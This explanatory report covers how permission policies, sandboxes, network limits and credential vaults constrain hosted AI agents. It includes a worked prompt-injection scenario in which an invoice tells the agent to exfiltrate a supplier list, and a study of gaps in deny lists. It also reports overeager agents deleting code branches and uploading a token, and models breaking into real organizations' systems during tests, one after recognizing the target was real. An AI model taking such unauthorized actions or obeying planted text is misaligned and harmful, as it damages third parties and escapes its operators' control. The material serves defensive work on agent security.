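# Permission policies, graders and human review as controls on hosted AI agents

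## What a hosted agent does and where its actions can be checked

A hosted agent is an AI model that uses tools to work through a task on a provider's servers. The customer describes the task, and the provider supplies the model, the machine on which commands run and the software that connects the two. The agent can open files, run programs, search the web and act on a company's other systems. It sometimes works for hours and on a schedule, with nobody watching. Customers have three main ways to constrain it. Permission policies determine whether an action runs, graders check the finished work against written criteria, and people approve individual actions or review results.

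Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sells a service of this kind called Claude Managed Agents. It opened as a public beta on 8 April 2026, according to the date on *Agenti Claude gestiti* (2026), the Italian edition of Anthropic's launch announcement. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* still described the service as a beta in November 2026, so the details below are from that month and may change.

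### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its input. The software around the model, called the harness, passes the request to the tool and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model works from. The model then writes another tool call or a final answer. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes this loop. Developers who reach the model through an ordinary programming interface have to build the loop themselves, while in a hosted service the provider runs it.

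Suppose a company asks a hosted agent to reconcile a month of supplier invoices with its ledger. The agent lists and reads the invoice files, then writes and runs a Python script that matches each invoice against an export of the ledger. Some suppliers bill in foreign currencies, so the agent looks up exchange rates on the web. It writes a report on the mismatches and proposes a ledger correction for each one through a tool the company built for that purpose.

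An attacker has planted text in one of the invoice files, instructing any AI model that opens it to send the company's supplier list to an outside address and propose a correction in the attacker's favour. When the agent reads the file, the harness puts the planted text into the same context as the accountant's request. No step in the loop forces the model to treat the request as an instruction and the planted text as data. Whether it does so depends on its training, and Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* warns customers, "Model behavior is not a security control."

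The loop also makes the tool call the unit that most controls work on. A single call can include many actions. The reconciliation script might open sixty files and contact several websites, but the harness receives all of this as one request to run one command.

### The parts of a hosted service

Customers of Claude Managed Agents create or receive four things. In the service's terms, an "agent" is a configuration that specifies the model, its standing instructions, its tools and its connections to outside services. An environment describes the sandbox, the isolated machine where the agent's commands run and its files are stored, including its installed software and network access. A session is one run of an agent in an environment. Events are the messages that the customer's application and the agent exchange during the session, and the service stores them as a record.

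The customer can define the configuration and the environment once and use them for many sessions. Each session gets its own fresh Linux container, even when other sessions share the same environment, so this month's invoices are not left over in the container for next month's run. Anthropic's *Start a session* explains that the agent starts work only when the customer sends a first message or task, which may go in the same request that creates the session.

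Anthropic keeps numbered versions of the agent configuration, and a customer can tie a session to one of them. It does not keep versions of environments. If a company loosens an environment's network settings in March and an auditor asks in June which rules applied to a given run, the company can answer only if it kept its own record of the change.

Where these parts run matters for control. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the company first put the harness, the session and the sandbox in a single container. When the container failed, the session was lost too. The code that the model wrote also ran beside the credentials for other systems, so a successful attack on the agent could expose them. Anthropic then moved the harness out of the container. The harness now calls the sandbox as it would call any other tool, and the credentials for connected services stay in a separate store.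 A proxy fetches them when a call needs them.

This separation makes credentials harder to steal. It does less to prevent their misuse, since an agent that can update a record through the proxy can also update the wrong one. Because of the separation, every tool call also has to leave the harness before it takes effect, and the service can stop it at that point.

The session is an append-only log stored outside both the harness and the sandbox. Anthropic says it keeps the log there so that, after a crash, a new harness can read it and resume from the last event. This separation should also keep the log away from any code the agent runs, though Anthropic does not present it as protection against tampering.

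The record for the invoices would begin with the accountant's message, followed by the agent's calls to read files and their results, the command that ran the script and its output, and the web lookups. Each call to a built-in tool or a tool on a connected server also includes the outcome of its permission check. When the agent proposes a correction, the session pauses until the company's application answers. Anthropic's *Session event stream* describes the same sequence of call, pause, answer and resumption for calls that wait for a person's approval. Afterwards, a developer can open the session in a viewer that, according to Anthropic's *Inspect sessions and track usage*, shows the inputs and results of the tool calls and lists the files the agent wrote to its output folder.

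A complete record is not evidence that the agent did its work well. A session goes idle with the same stated reason whether the agent finishes its turn or somebody interrupts it. OpenAI, whose hosted agents use similar sessions, events and saved items, tells developers that a completed turn does not guarantee that every tool succeeded, and that they should inspect the output.

### Three kinds of tool

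The built-in set has eight tools, listed in Anthropic's *Tools*. Bash runs shell commands. Read, write and edit work on files, glob finds files by patterns in their names, and grep searches the text inside them. Web_fetch retrieves the content of a given web address, and web_search searches the web. A customer who includes the set gets all eight unless the configuration switches some off.

The listed tools overlap. Bash can do most of what the file tools do, and if the sandbox has network access, it can also send requests to websites, including requests that change something there. Switching off web_fetch therefore doesn't cut an agent off from the web.

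A second kind of tool runs on outside servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to other services. The customer names the servers in the agent's configuration and supplies the credentials when a session starts. By default, the agent can use every tool a server offers, according to Anthropic's *MCP connector*, and the server's operator may add tools later. A customer who wants to review new tools before the agent can use them can turn all tools off by default and enable individual tools by name.

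Custom tools run in the customer's application. The model writes a structured request, the customer's code carries it out or declines to, and the application sends back a result. The company's tool for ledger corrections is a custom tool.

| Tools | Where the work happens | Does a permission policy apply? | Use on the invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| bash, read, write, edit, glob, grep | The session's sandbox | Yes | Reading files, running the script, writing the report |
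| web_fetch, web_search | Anthropic's servers | Yes | Looking up exchange rates |
| Tools on MCP servers | The outside server | Yes | None, though an accounting service could connect this way |
| Custom tools | The customer's application | No | Proposing ledger corrections |

The sandbox contains only six of the eight built-in tools and nothing from the last two rows. (Customers may also run the sandbox on their own infrastructure, in which case their machines do the work of the first row.) The permission system has a different gap, since Anthropic's *Permission policies* states that policies do not govern custom tools because these run under the customer's control. That division is reasonable, but it puts the most consequential step of the invoice task, the change to the books, outside the provider's checks. If the company's application applies every correction it receives, no permission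 policy will stop a bad one. Qoder, another platform for hosted agents, makes the same division. Its *Permission policies* states that built-in and MCP calls go through an evaluation, while a custom call always pauses for the customer's application to execute it.

### Four causes of harmful actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The post is about Claude Code, the company's coding tool, but the reasons also apply to the hosted service because all four concern how a model chooses an action, and both products use the same loop.

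An agent takes an overeager action when it understands the user's goal and, in trying to help, does something the user didn't authorize. For example, if a ledger export lacks a column, the agent might find a database password in an old settings file and use it to query the live ledger. Anthropic considers this behaviour hard to catch because it looks like ordinary problem-solving and involves no hostile reasoning.

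An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an action will affect. For example, it might propose forty trial corrections to a ledger it thinks is for testing, when it is actually the real one.

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, such as a file, a web page or a tool's output, to redirect the agent from the user's task to the attacker's. The doctored invoice is an example, and the exchange-rate page could be another if somebody had tampered with it.

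The last cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. In the period of its 4.6 models, Anthropic wrote that it was not then seeing this in practice, though it evaluates each model for it before release. By November 2026 the service's documentation listed several later generations, so that statement is weak evidence about the models customers now run.

The evidence behind the list is uneven, and all of it comes from the provider. Anthropic reports three incidents from its internal log. One agent deleted branches of code on a shared server after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, but the first could as easily count as an honest mistake, which suggests that the line between these two causes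 is a matter of judgement. The post does not report how often each cause occurs.

The distinction between causes hardly matters for a control that acts before the tool call runs. Anthropic blocks the action in all four cases, and a command that sends the supplier list to a stranger is equally unwelcome whether the agent was tricked, confused or trying too hard.

### Before, during and after an action

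The permission policy is the first check. After the model writes a tool call and before the call runs, the policy allows it, refuses it or holds it for a person. If it holds the call, the session pauses with an approval request, and someone allows or denies that one call. An action classifier, a model that judges each tool call before it runs, works at the same point. Claude Code has one and also scans tool results for planted instructions before the agent reads them.

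Once a call is running, the sandbox limits which files the reconciliation script can access and, through its network settings, which hosts it can contact. These limits apply even to commands that nobody foresaw. A person following the session can also interrupt the agent, although the interruption may take effect more slowly while tool calls are in progress.

The remaining checks apply to what the agent has produced. A grader is a separate model instance that compares the finished work with a rubric, a written list of criteria, and can send the work back for revision. In a review task, a person judges a result before anyone uses it, or a plan before the agent takes its first action. In Anthropic's account of how the software company Notion uses the service, users assign tasks from a board, and the finished code, slides and websites come back to the workspace for review.

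A control can only prevent an action that has not yet taken effect. Suppose the agent follows both instructions in the doctored invoice. It sends the supplier list out of the sandbox during the run, which only a refused call or a closed network route could have prevented. The report may still be correct, so a grader using a rubric about totals and exchange rates would have no basis for failing it. The false ledger correction is only a proposal when the agent submits it, so a reviewer at the company can still reject it if the company's application waits for a review before applying it.

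## Permission policies: which tool calls run, wait or are refused

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, define a permission policy as a function with four inputs and three possible answers:

D: T × A × Σ × P → {allow, ask, deny}

T stands for the tools and A for the arguments the model passes to them, such as the text of a shell command or the path of a file. Σ stands for the state of the session, including conditions such as a read-only mode, and P stands for the rules in force. Jin and colleagues write "prompt" instead of "ask".

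Each rule in this scheme has an outcome and three conditions, which cover the tool's name, its arguments and the state. The rule matches a call only when all three conditions hold. For example, a rule for the invoice agent could set the outcome to refusal when the agent calls the write tool on a path inside the ledger folder and nobody is watching the session.

Rules can contradict each other, so a policy also needs an order for applying them. Agentao, the paper's harness, first refuses calls that fail its fixed safety checks. In read-only mode it then refuses every tool that can change something. Next it applies the deny rules for the current run, then the host application's rules, then the rules of the chosen mode. Within each of the last two sets, the first matching rule decides. If no rule matches, the call waits for confirmation if the tool is flagged as requiring it, and otherwise runs.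 Jin and colleagues describe the procedure as conservative, though they claim no formal safety guarantees for it. However, the final step allows any call that the rules overlooked if the tool's developer did not flag the tool.

The harness determines whether a tool call runs, waits or is refused, regardless of what the model has read. Anthropic says of Claude Code that instructions in a prompt shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the harness allows. The planted text in the doctored invoice can therefore change which calls the model writes, but not the rules that apply to them.

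### Three policies and two defaults

Policies in Claude Managed Agents are simpler than this general form. The customer sets each built-in tool and each tool on an MCP server to always_allow, always_ask or auto. Under always_allow, every call runs immediately. Under always_ask, the session pauses at every call until someone allows or denies it. Under auto, Anthropic's server evaluates each call and runs it, refuses it or, if it reaches no verdict, pauses for a person to decide.

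Both always_allow and always_ask apply regardless of a call's arguments or the session's state. If bash is set to always_ask, the session pauses whether a command lists a folder or deletes it. Only auto distinguishes between calls to the same tool.

No permission policy always refuses a call. A customer who never wants the agent to use a tool disables it, which removes it from the agent. If the model tries to call the tool anyway, the server refuses without checking a policy or asking anyone. Under always_ask, the agent can still call the tool, and whether the call runs depends on whoever answers the request.

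Built-in tools default to always_allow and MCP tools to always_ask. Anthropic explains the stricter default by noting that a server's operator could add tools later, which would otherwise run without anyone's approval. The sandbox presumably justifies the looser default for built-in tools, but a customer who includes the built-in set and configures nothing else gets an agent that can run any shell command in its sandbox without approval.

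A customer can change the default policy for a whole set of tools and then override it for single tools. Setting a trusted MCP server to always_allow avoids many interruptions, but the setting also applies to any tools the operator adds later, unless the customer has switched new tools off by default. An override entry for an MCP tool accepts only a name, an on-off switch and a policy, according to Anthropic, so a company can't allow payments below 500 euros and hold larger ones.

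Changes to these settings apply only to new sessions. If a developer notices the invoice agent running odd commands and sets bash to always_ask in the agent's configuration, the session in progress continues under the old policy. Anthropic's *Session operations* describes how to change the policy for that one session, but the session has to be idle, so the developer must first interrupt the agent and wait. The update also replaces the whole list of tools. If the new list includes the built-in set but leaves out its overrides, bash goes back to always_allow.

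### Settings for the invoice agent

A company could configure the tools for its invoice task like this:

| Tools | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| read, write, edit, glob, grep, web_search | always_allow | The agent needs them throughout the task |
| bash | always_ask | A person should see each shell command before it runs |
| web_fetch | Disabled | The company expects web_search to find the exchange rates |
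| propose_correction, which takes an invoice number and a new amount | No policy, as for any custom tool | The company's application handles each correction |

In the agent's configuration, the company sets always_allow as the default for all built-in tools and lists bash and web_fetch as exceptions.

Four calls from a session with the doctored invoice show how the settings work.

| Tool call | Setting that applies | What happens |
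|---|---|---|
| read opens the doctored invoice | always_allow, from the default | The call runs, and the planted text enters the model's context |
| bash runs the reconciliation script | always_ask, from the override | The session pauses until someone at the company answers |
| web_fetch requests a page at the attacker's address | Tool disabled | The server refuses the call |
| propose_correction submits the false correction | None | The company's application receives the request and decides |

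The session's record marks the first call "allow", the second "ask" and the third "deny", and it names the policy that produced each of the first two outcomes. The correction is the only call that could change the books, but it has no such mark, so an auditor who searches the record for permission decisions will not find it.

After the refusal, the agent might try to send the supplier list with a shell command instead. That call would pause like the reconciliation script, and the policy would not help whoever answers to tell the two apart.

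The exemption of custom tools also has an advantage. The company's own code receives the arguments of each correction and can apply any rule to them, including rules that none of the three policies can express. For example, it could reject amounts above a limit, compare the invoice number with the purchase records or send every correction to a reviewer.

### Rules that match the text of a command

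Claude Code lets users write rules about arguments. A rule names a tool and may add a pattern in parentheses, in which an asterisk stands for any text. `Bash(git log *)` covers every command that begins with "git log", while `Bash(git *)` covers every git command. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. If a team denies `Bash(aws *)`, which covers all commands to Amazon's cloud service, and allows `Bash(aws s3 ls)`, which only lists stored files, Claude Code still refuses the listing.

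An agent often joins several commands in one line. Claude Code splits the line and checks each command. The line runs without a prompt only if every command qualifies, and it is blocked if any command matches a deny rule.

In the Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents on Claude Code's harness, a tool call can pass through six steps: hooks, deny rules, ask rules, the permission mode, allow rules and a callback. Hooks are scripts that the developer attaches to the harness, and the callback is a function in the developer's application that decides any call the earlier steps haven't resolved. A call that an earlier step approves never reaches the callback, so developers who put their safety checks there and also pre-approve a tool by name have switched off those checks for that tool, usually without noticing. For agents that run unattended, a mode called dontAsk refuses any call that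 would otherwise prompt for approval, so the agent doesn't stall waiting for an answer.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a catalogue of design decisions, treats this order as a principle, so no later layer may turn a refusal into permission. It also states that allow rules in a project's files take effect only after the user has declared the folder trustworthy, because a teammate or a stranger may have written them. Claude Code has an exception to the rule on refusals for extensions called mods. A mod that the user installs can approve a call that a deny rule refuses, unless the machine has centrally managed settings or the user has logged in with a Team or Enterprise account.

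Other harnesses resolve conflicts differently. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, applies the last rule that matches, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven such systems. With the two cloud rules above, the listing would run if the allow rule came later and be refused if the deny rule did. Agentao would do the reverse within one list, because it applies the first match. A team that moves its rules from one harness to another can therefore get the opposite result from the same list. CUGA, an agent from IBM, gives each approval policy a priority. It looks for tool calls in the code the agent has written, pauses if a policy covers one of them and applies the policy with the highest priority, as Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues explain in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026).

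When no rule matches, OpenCode by default allows actions inside the project folder and asks mainly about files outside it and files that hold secrets. Claude Code, in its ordinary mode, asks about any command that no rule allows, except for a fixed set of read-only commands.

Pattern rules are limited because they match the text of a command, and different texts can have the same effect. Anthropic warns that a deny rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" it names. The matching also changes between versions, so an unchanged rule can have a different effect after an update. In one release, Anthropic extended deny rules to commands started through certain helper programs and stopped an allow rule for a file-search command from approving deletions.

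*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) documents how much work a deny list can take. Roy runs a coding agent on a physics program, some of whose files contain unpublished models. The compiler has to read those files, but the agent must not. Over five weeks, Roy's deny list for two protected paths, a folder and a single file, grew from 14 rules to 586. The first three revisions added 118, 13 and 4 new command names. The last added none, but fifteen commands had been blocked only for the folder, and it blocked them for the file too.

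Roy then listed fifteen ways in which the protected text could reach the agent. The permission rules covered three of them and the sandbox covered nine, including two that the rules also covered. Neither covered the remaining five. Roy arrived at these counts mostly by reasoning about the documentation and the shell. He saw only two of the fifteen refused in practice, and nobody else checked the classification. The counts describe one researcher's configuration and can't serve as a rate of successful attacks.

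The list also blocked harmless work. In seven weeks the harness refused 64 calls. In 54 of them, the agent had chained several commands and only one contained a guarded term, but the harness refused the whole chain.

Roy contrasts the deny list with an older design from operating systems, a table of what each program may do to each type of file. Unlike a deny list, the table refuses anything its author left out. Customers of Claude Managed Agents can apply this safer design to whole tools by disabling all of them and then enabling the few that a task needs. To filter shell commands by pattern, they would have to write the filter into the application that answers approval requests.

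### Why an open shell outweighs the other settings

A company that worries about changes to its files might set write and edit to always_ask and bash to always_allow. These settings achieve little, because the agent can use bash to change the same files without waiting for approval. How strict the whole configuration is therefore depends on the setting for bash.

Claude Code partly closes this gap by applying deny rules for files to the shell commands it recognizes, such as cat and sed, and to files that receive a command's output. The rules don't apply to scripts that open files themselves. Anthropic refers users to the sandbox for limits that hold regardless of the command's text.

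Agents usually work by running scripts, so rules about interpreters are especially broad. An interpreter is a program that runs code in a particular language, such as Python, which the reconciliation script uses. Suppose an accountant tires of approving that script each month, and the harness offers to save a rule that allows "python" followed by anything. The rule would cover the reconciliation script and any other Python program the agent writes, which could read the supplier list, delete the reports, contact a website or start other programs. Allowing only one named script is narrower, but it offers little assurance if the agent can edit that script.

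Claude Managed Agents has no command patterns, so customers can't make this mistake. They can only set one policy for all bash commands, and always_allow permits more than any interpreter rule would.

Alternatively, the company could disable bash, write the matching script itself and offer it to the agent as a custom tool. The agent would still read invoices, look up exchange rates and write its report, but it could no longer run its own code. This suits a task that stays the same each month. If a supplier changes its invoice format, a developer at the company has to adapt the script because the agent can't.

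### How people set their rules

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had manually created an allow rule for Bash. It adds that 5% allow any shell command and "another 43%" have interpreter rules, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent.

The post does not specify whether the 5% and the 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote Bash rules. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a Bash rule gave the agent an almost unrestricted shell. In the second, about half of them did, or 24% of active users. The first reading fits the numbers better, since 5 and 43 add up to almost 49.5. On either reading, many users had given up most of the control the prompts were meant to provide. A quarter of interactive sessions also started in a mode that skips permission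 prompts.

These are the provider's own counts, from a post that argues for replacing manual approval with a classifier. They cover users of a coding tool, and customers who configure hosted agents for a company may choose differently. Anthropic has responded to the pattern by making the harness disregard, in Claude Code's auto mode, allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code.

People without a technical background struggle to write patterns for shell commands. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) examines rules about consequences instead. The user sets "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Software then has to work out which tools belong to which kind.

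Yan built a version in which a language model sorts tools into kinds based on their names, descriptions and input formats, and compared its answers with the labels of three human annotators. In a simulation of "never" rules, the software failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user lowered the share of missed tools to 11% but raised the share wrongly blocked to 7%. Yan concludes that the sorting is too unreliable to be a security boundary by itself.

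In a separate experiment on how people use such rules, Yan did the sorting by hand, so these errors did not affect it. The participants, 113 US adults who did not work in the software industry, each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, covering email, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. The task required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, deleting an old timesheet or reading private messages.

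In one group, 34 people approved or denied every action. In a second group of 44, a model let eight actions run and passed to the participant the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach. The remaining 35 people wrote four rules before the day began, and the assistant followed them.

The group with its own rules blocked the smallest share of overreach actions, 97 of 245 (40%), compared with 60% in the group that decided case by case and 54% in the group with automated review. After adjustment, the gap between the group with its own rules and the case-by-case group was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap with the automated review group was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

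Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so most rules postponed the decision. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, 133 had a participant's approval and 15 ran under an "allow" rule. People in this group approved 67% of the overreach actions they were asked about during the day, compared with 40% for those who decided on every action.

Participants preferred "ask" partly because the categories were broad. A rule that forbids all spending, for example, would also have stopped the airport ride that the task required. This doesn't explain the preference for private information, where both actions were overreach and a "never" rule would have blocked nothing else. Still, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" for that category, which was reasonable because they could not know in advance which actions would come up that day.

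The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but did not reliably shorten the total time, including time spent writing the rules. Participants in all three groups reported a similarly high sense of control, so those with the weakest protection could not tell from that feeling that they were less protected.

The experiment is limited because nobody's money or data was at stake and the day was short. The three designs also differ in more than who wrote the rules, so the experiment can't show that writing them made people more lenient. The group with rules saw a prompt only where it had chosen "ask", which makes the approval rates hard to compare. Yan assigned people at random at first, but later recruited more people for the rules group alone. In the original random sample, which had only 16 people in the rules group, the gap between that group and case-by-case approval was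 25 points, so the later recruits do not explain the result.

The "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions but also 11 actions that the task required. Yan suggests narrower rules based on a user's repeated decisions. For example, after a user has approved several messages to the same recipient, the assistant could propose a rule that allows messages to that person but still requires approval for messages to anyone else.

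## Sandbox and network limits on allowed actions

A permission policy determines whether the reconciliation script runs, but the environment limits which files and hosts the script can reach. Those limits apply to every step the script takes, even if the person who approved the command never read the code.

### Files in the sandbox

In Claude Managed Agents, a cloud sandbox is a Linux container with up to 8 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk space. Its preinstalled software, listed in Anthropic's *Cloud sandbox reference*, includes several programming languages, a web browser that scripts can control, and tools for spreadsheets and PDF files. The customer adds the material for the task, such as invoices or a code repository.

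The agent can read all of this material. Pluto Security, a security vendor that tested the service from inside a sandbox in spring 2026, judged the container's isolation strong but found the files in it fully open to the agent. Anyone whose planted instructions the agent follows can therefore reach those files too. The surest way to protect a file is to leave it out of the container. The invoice agent needs this month's invoices and a ledger export. If the company attaches its whole accounting folder, it also exposes the payroll files.

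### Limited and unrestricted networking

An environment has one of two network modes. With unrestricted networking, code in the sandbox can contact any internet host except those on a general safety blocklist. With limited networking, it can contact only the hosts the customer lists in allowed_hosts. If that list is empty, the sandbox can't contact any outside host, though files and repositories attached to the session remain available.

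Each entry is a host name, optionally with a wildcard. `example.com` matches only that name, while `*.example.com` matches every subdomain but not `example.com` itself. Entries can't contain a path, so a company that needs one page on a site has to allow access to the whole host.

Two more switches, both off by default, add hosts to the list. The first, allow_mcp_servers, adds the hosts of the MCP servers in the agent's configuration. If it is off and a server's host is missing from allowed_hosts, the service won't create the session.

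The other switch, allow_package_managers, allows connections to 36 hosts from which developers download software, including GitHub, GitLab and the public registries for Python and JavaScript packages. Anthropic maintains this list and can change it. Customers must turn the switch on to have the service install a package in advance, even if allowed_hosts already includes the right registry. Preinstalling one small library therefore gives the sandbox access to the whole list, including some hosts that accept uploads from anyone with an account. The invoice agent can probably do without the switch, since the sandbox already has the usual Python libraries for tables, spreadsheets and PDF files.

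Pluto tried to bypass the network controls in several ways and failed each time. It also warned that in limited mode the sandbox may reach some Anthropic platform hosts that the customer never listed, which matters to a company that has to document every destination. These are one vendor's results for an early version of a beta, but they come from outside Anthropic.

### Limits on web search and web fetch

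The web_search and web_fetch tools run on Anthropic's servers, so blocking the sandbox's connections doesn't affect them. In limited mode, Anthropic applies allowed_hosts to these tools as well. A web_fetch call to an unlisted host returns an error, and web_search leaves out results from unlisted hosts. The two switches don't add hosts for the web tools. With allow_package_managers on, a shell command can download a file from GitHub, but web_fetch still can't open a GitHub page unless its host is listed.

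Unrestricted networking doesn't limit the web tools, but customers can restrict each one in the agent's configuration by listing either allowed or blocked domains. These lists apply only to the web tools, so bash can still reach a blocked site on an unrestricted network.

The invoice agent needs a website with exchange rates. In limited mode, web_search returns nothing from that site until the company adds it to allowed_hosts, but that entry also lets scripts in the sandbox contact the site. A cloud environment has no setting that opens a site to the search tool alone. The company could avoid opening the site by attaching a file with the month's rates.

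### Network defaults

Sandboxes that customers create through the API have unrestricted networking by default, while those they create through Claude Studio have limited networking. Anthropic recommends limited networking unless the agent must reach sites that nobody can list in advance, so the API default goes against Anthropic's own advice. Under the default tool policy, always_allow, an agent in an unrestricted sandbox can also send the results of its commands almost anywhere without approval.

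Google offers hosted agents through two services with opposite network defaults. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* describes a sandbox with no external network access until the developer lists the allowed domains. In the Gemini API, the sandbox can contact any host unless the developer restricts it, according to the developer guide *Gemini Managed Agents*. A team that moves an agent from Google Cloud to the Gemini API and leaves the network settings blank therefore gives a sandbox that had no external access unrestricted access.

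| Service | Network access by default | How the customer can restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Managed Agents, through the API | Open, except for a safety blocklist | List of hosts, with wildcards |
| Claude Managed Agents, through Claude Studio | Limited | Limited already |
| OpenAI-hosted sandbox | Open | List of 1 to 100 exact host names, or no access |
| Google Cloud's Agent Platform | Closed | Closed already; a list of domains opens it |
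| Google's Gemini API | Open | List of domains |

OpenAI also lets customers save a sandbox configuration as a template. A session that uses the template can narrow its network policy but can't broaden it, so a security team can set a limit for every developer who starts from the template. Pluto found no equivalent in Claude Managed Agents in April 2026. Each environment was configured separately, and nothing stopped a developer from shipping a permissive one.

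The services also differ in how long files last. Each Claude session starts with a fresh container. On Google Cloud, a sandbox lasts for seven days after its last use and several agents can share it, so a file that a misled agent alters may still be there when another agent uses the sandbox days later.

### Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

If a company puts a password or an access key in a file in the sandbox, any script the agent runs can read it, and planted text could persuade the agent to send it away. The separate credential store, called a vault, avoids this. For example, the invoice agent might use a command-line program to download the ledger export from an accounting service. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* explains the steps:

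1. The company stores the key in the vault, together with a variable name and the hosts that may receive the key.
2. The sandbox receives a placeholder under that name.
3. The program puts the placeholder in its request to the accounting service.
4. As the request leaves the sandbox, the service replaces the placeholder with the real key, but only if the request goes to one of the approved hosts.

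The key's host list is separate from allowed_hosts, which determines where the sandbox can connect. Anthropic's *Credentials* allows up to 16 entries for each key. If the customer leaves the key unrestricted, only the environment's network settings limit where it can be sent. If those are unrestricted too, the real key can be sent to almost any host on the internet, so the placeholder protects very little.

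OpenAI's vaults also combine a placeholder with two host lists. The placeholder works only in requests that leave the sandbox. For a computation that would need the real key inside the sandbox, such as signing a request, OpenAI advises developers to keep the key in their own application and offer the operation to the agent as a tool.

When a customer replaces a key, for instance after a suspected leak, running sessions in Claude Managed Agents use the new value from their next call. In OpenAI's service, an existing sandbox keeps the old value until the customer starts a new session. Deleting a key from OpenAI's vault doesn't cancel it, so the customer must also cancel it with the service that issued it.

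Pluto considers the vault the strongest security feature of Claude Managed Agents. The agent never sees the keys in the vault, but it can still misuse them if it is misled. The company can reduce that risk by issuing a key that only permits downloads.

Google Cloud similarly limits credentials for the storage folders a customer attaches. The sandbox gets an access token that opens only those folders, not the project's other files.

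### When the customer runs the sandbox

Customers who don't want to keep their files in Anthropic's cloud can run the sandbox themselves. They install a worker, a program that collects sessions from a queue, runs each tool call on their own machines and returns the result. Anthropic still runs the model and the agent loop.

A second Anthropic announcement titled *New in Claude Managed Agents*, on self-hosted sandboxes, says that files and repositories "don't leave" the company's perimeter. This is true only of the files as a whole, because Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* explains that the inputs and outputs of tool calls still go to Anthropic so that the model can use them. For example, when the agent reads an invoice, the text it reads is sent to Anthropic.

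Anthropic's *Security model* also makes the customer responsible for most of the protection, including the firewall, the software in the sandbox, key storage and the isolation of tools from one another. Anthropic doesn't inspect the customer's setup. In Anthropic's introductory example, the agent's commands run directly on the machine that hosts the worker, so the "sandbox" isn't isolated unless the customer adds isolation.

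A session can use a memory store, a collection of files that Anthropic keeps outside the sandbox. If the customer makes the store read-only, an agent in a self-hosted sandbox can't change the stored original, but it can still use bash to change the local copy. Later tool calls in that session may then read the altered version. Anthropic advises customers who can't accept this to disable bash.

The worker needs its own key to collect sessions. OpenAI has a similar arrangement, and its *Sandbox security* warns that code written by the agent can read the worker's key. OpenAI therefore restricts that key to connecting environments and tells customers to keep their more powerful application key elsewhere. Anthropic's equivalent key covers one environment's work queue, and Anthropic suggests separate environments for users who shouldn't have access to each other's sessions.

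Web search and web fetch still run on Anthropic's servers when the environment is self-hosted, so only the domain lists in the tools' own settings limit them. For the invoice task, self-hosting has an advantage over the cloud environment because the company can close its firewall to everything except the connections the worker needs and still let web_search use the exchange-rate site.

### The invoice task under limited networking

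Suppose the company uses a cloud environment in limited mode, lists only a central bank's website for exchange rates and leaves both switches off. The agent follows the instructions in the doctored invoice and writes a command to send the supplier list to the attacker's address. The accountant, who has approved similar commands before, approves it. The command runs, but the network blocks the connection whether or not anyone has recognized the attack, so the list stays in the sandbox.

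The false ledger correction goes through anyway. It is a custom tool call, so it never uses the sandbox's network.

An allowed host can also receive data that it shouldn't. The network rule checks a request's destination but not its content, and Pluto warns that data could leave through any domain on the list. The risk is small for a central bank's website and greater for a service where outsiders also hold accounts.

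OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an additional setting for its coding agent, Codex, that can limit requests to the types that normally retrieve information. This reduces the risk but does not remove it because, as Anthropic points out, even a request that only fetches a page can change data on some sites. The network settings for Claude Managed Agents do not include this option.

Network limits also don't protect the files the agent is working on. Without contacting any host, the agent could overwrite the ledger export, delete invoices that don't match or save a report full of errors. The company can start again if it kept the originals, but damage is harder to undo if the agent's changes leave the sandbox as part of the task, such as updates to a shared code repository.

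### Three real organizations reached from misconfigured tests

All these limits depend on somebody setting them correctly. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed a case in which nobody had done so. Claude models were doing security exercises in which they had to break into fictional computer systems and find a hidden piece of information. The evaluation company Irregular provided the test environments. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

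In six runs, the models gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. Four of these runs affected the same organization, exposing credentials and a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, code from the model ran on 15 real systems.

The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic found them in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 runs after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed anything.

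The sentence in the prompt did not close the connection, and it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. With the network open, only the models' own judgement could stop them during a run. Claude Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing that its target was real. Claude Mythos 5 suspected this but concluded that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model broke in, then stopped when it realized the target was real. Anthropic warns against inferring a trend from the three incidents, which were not a controlled comparison.

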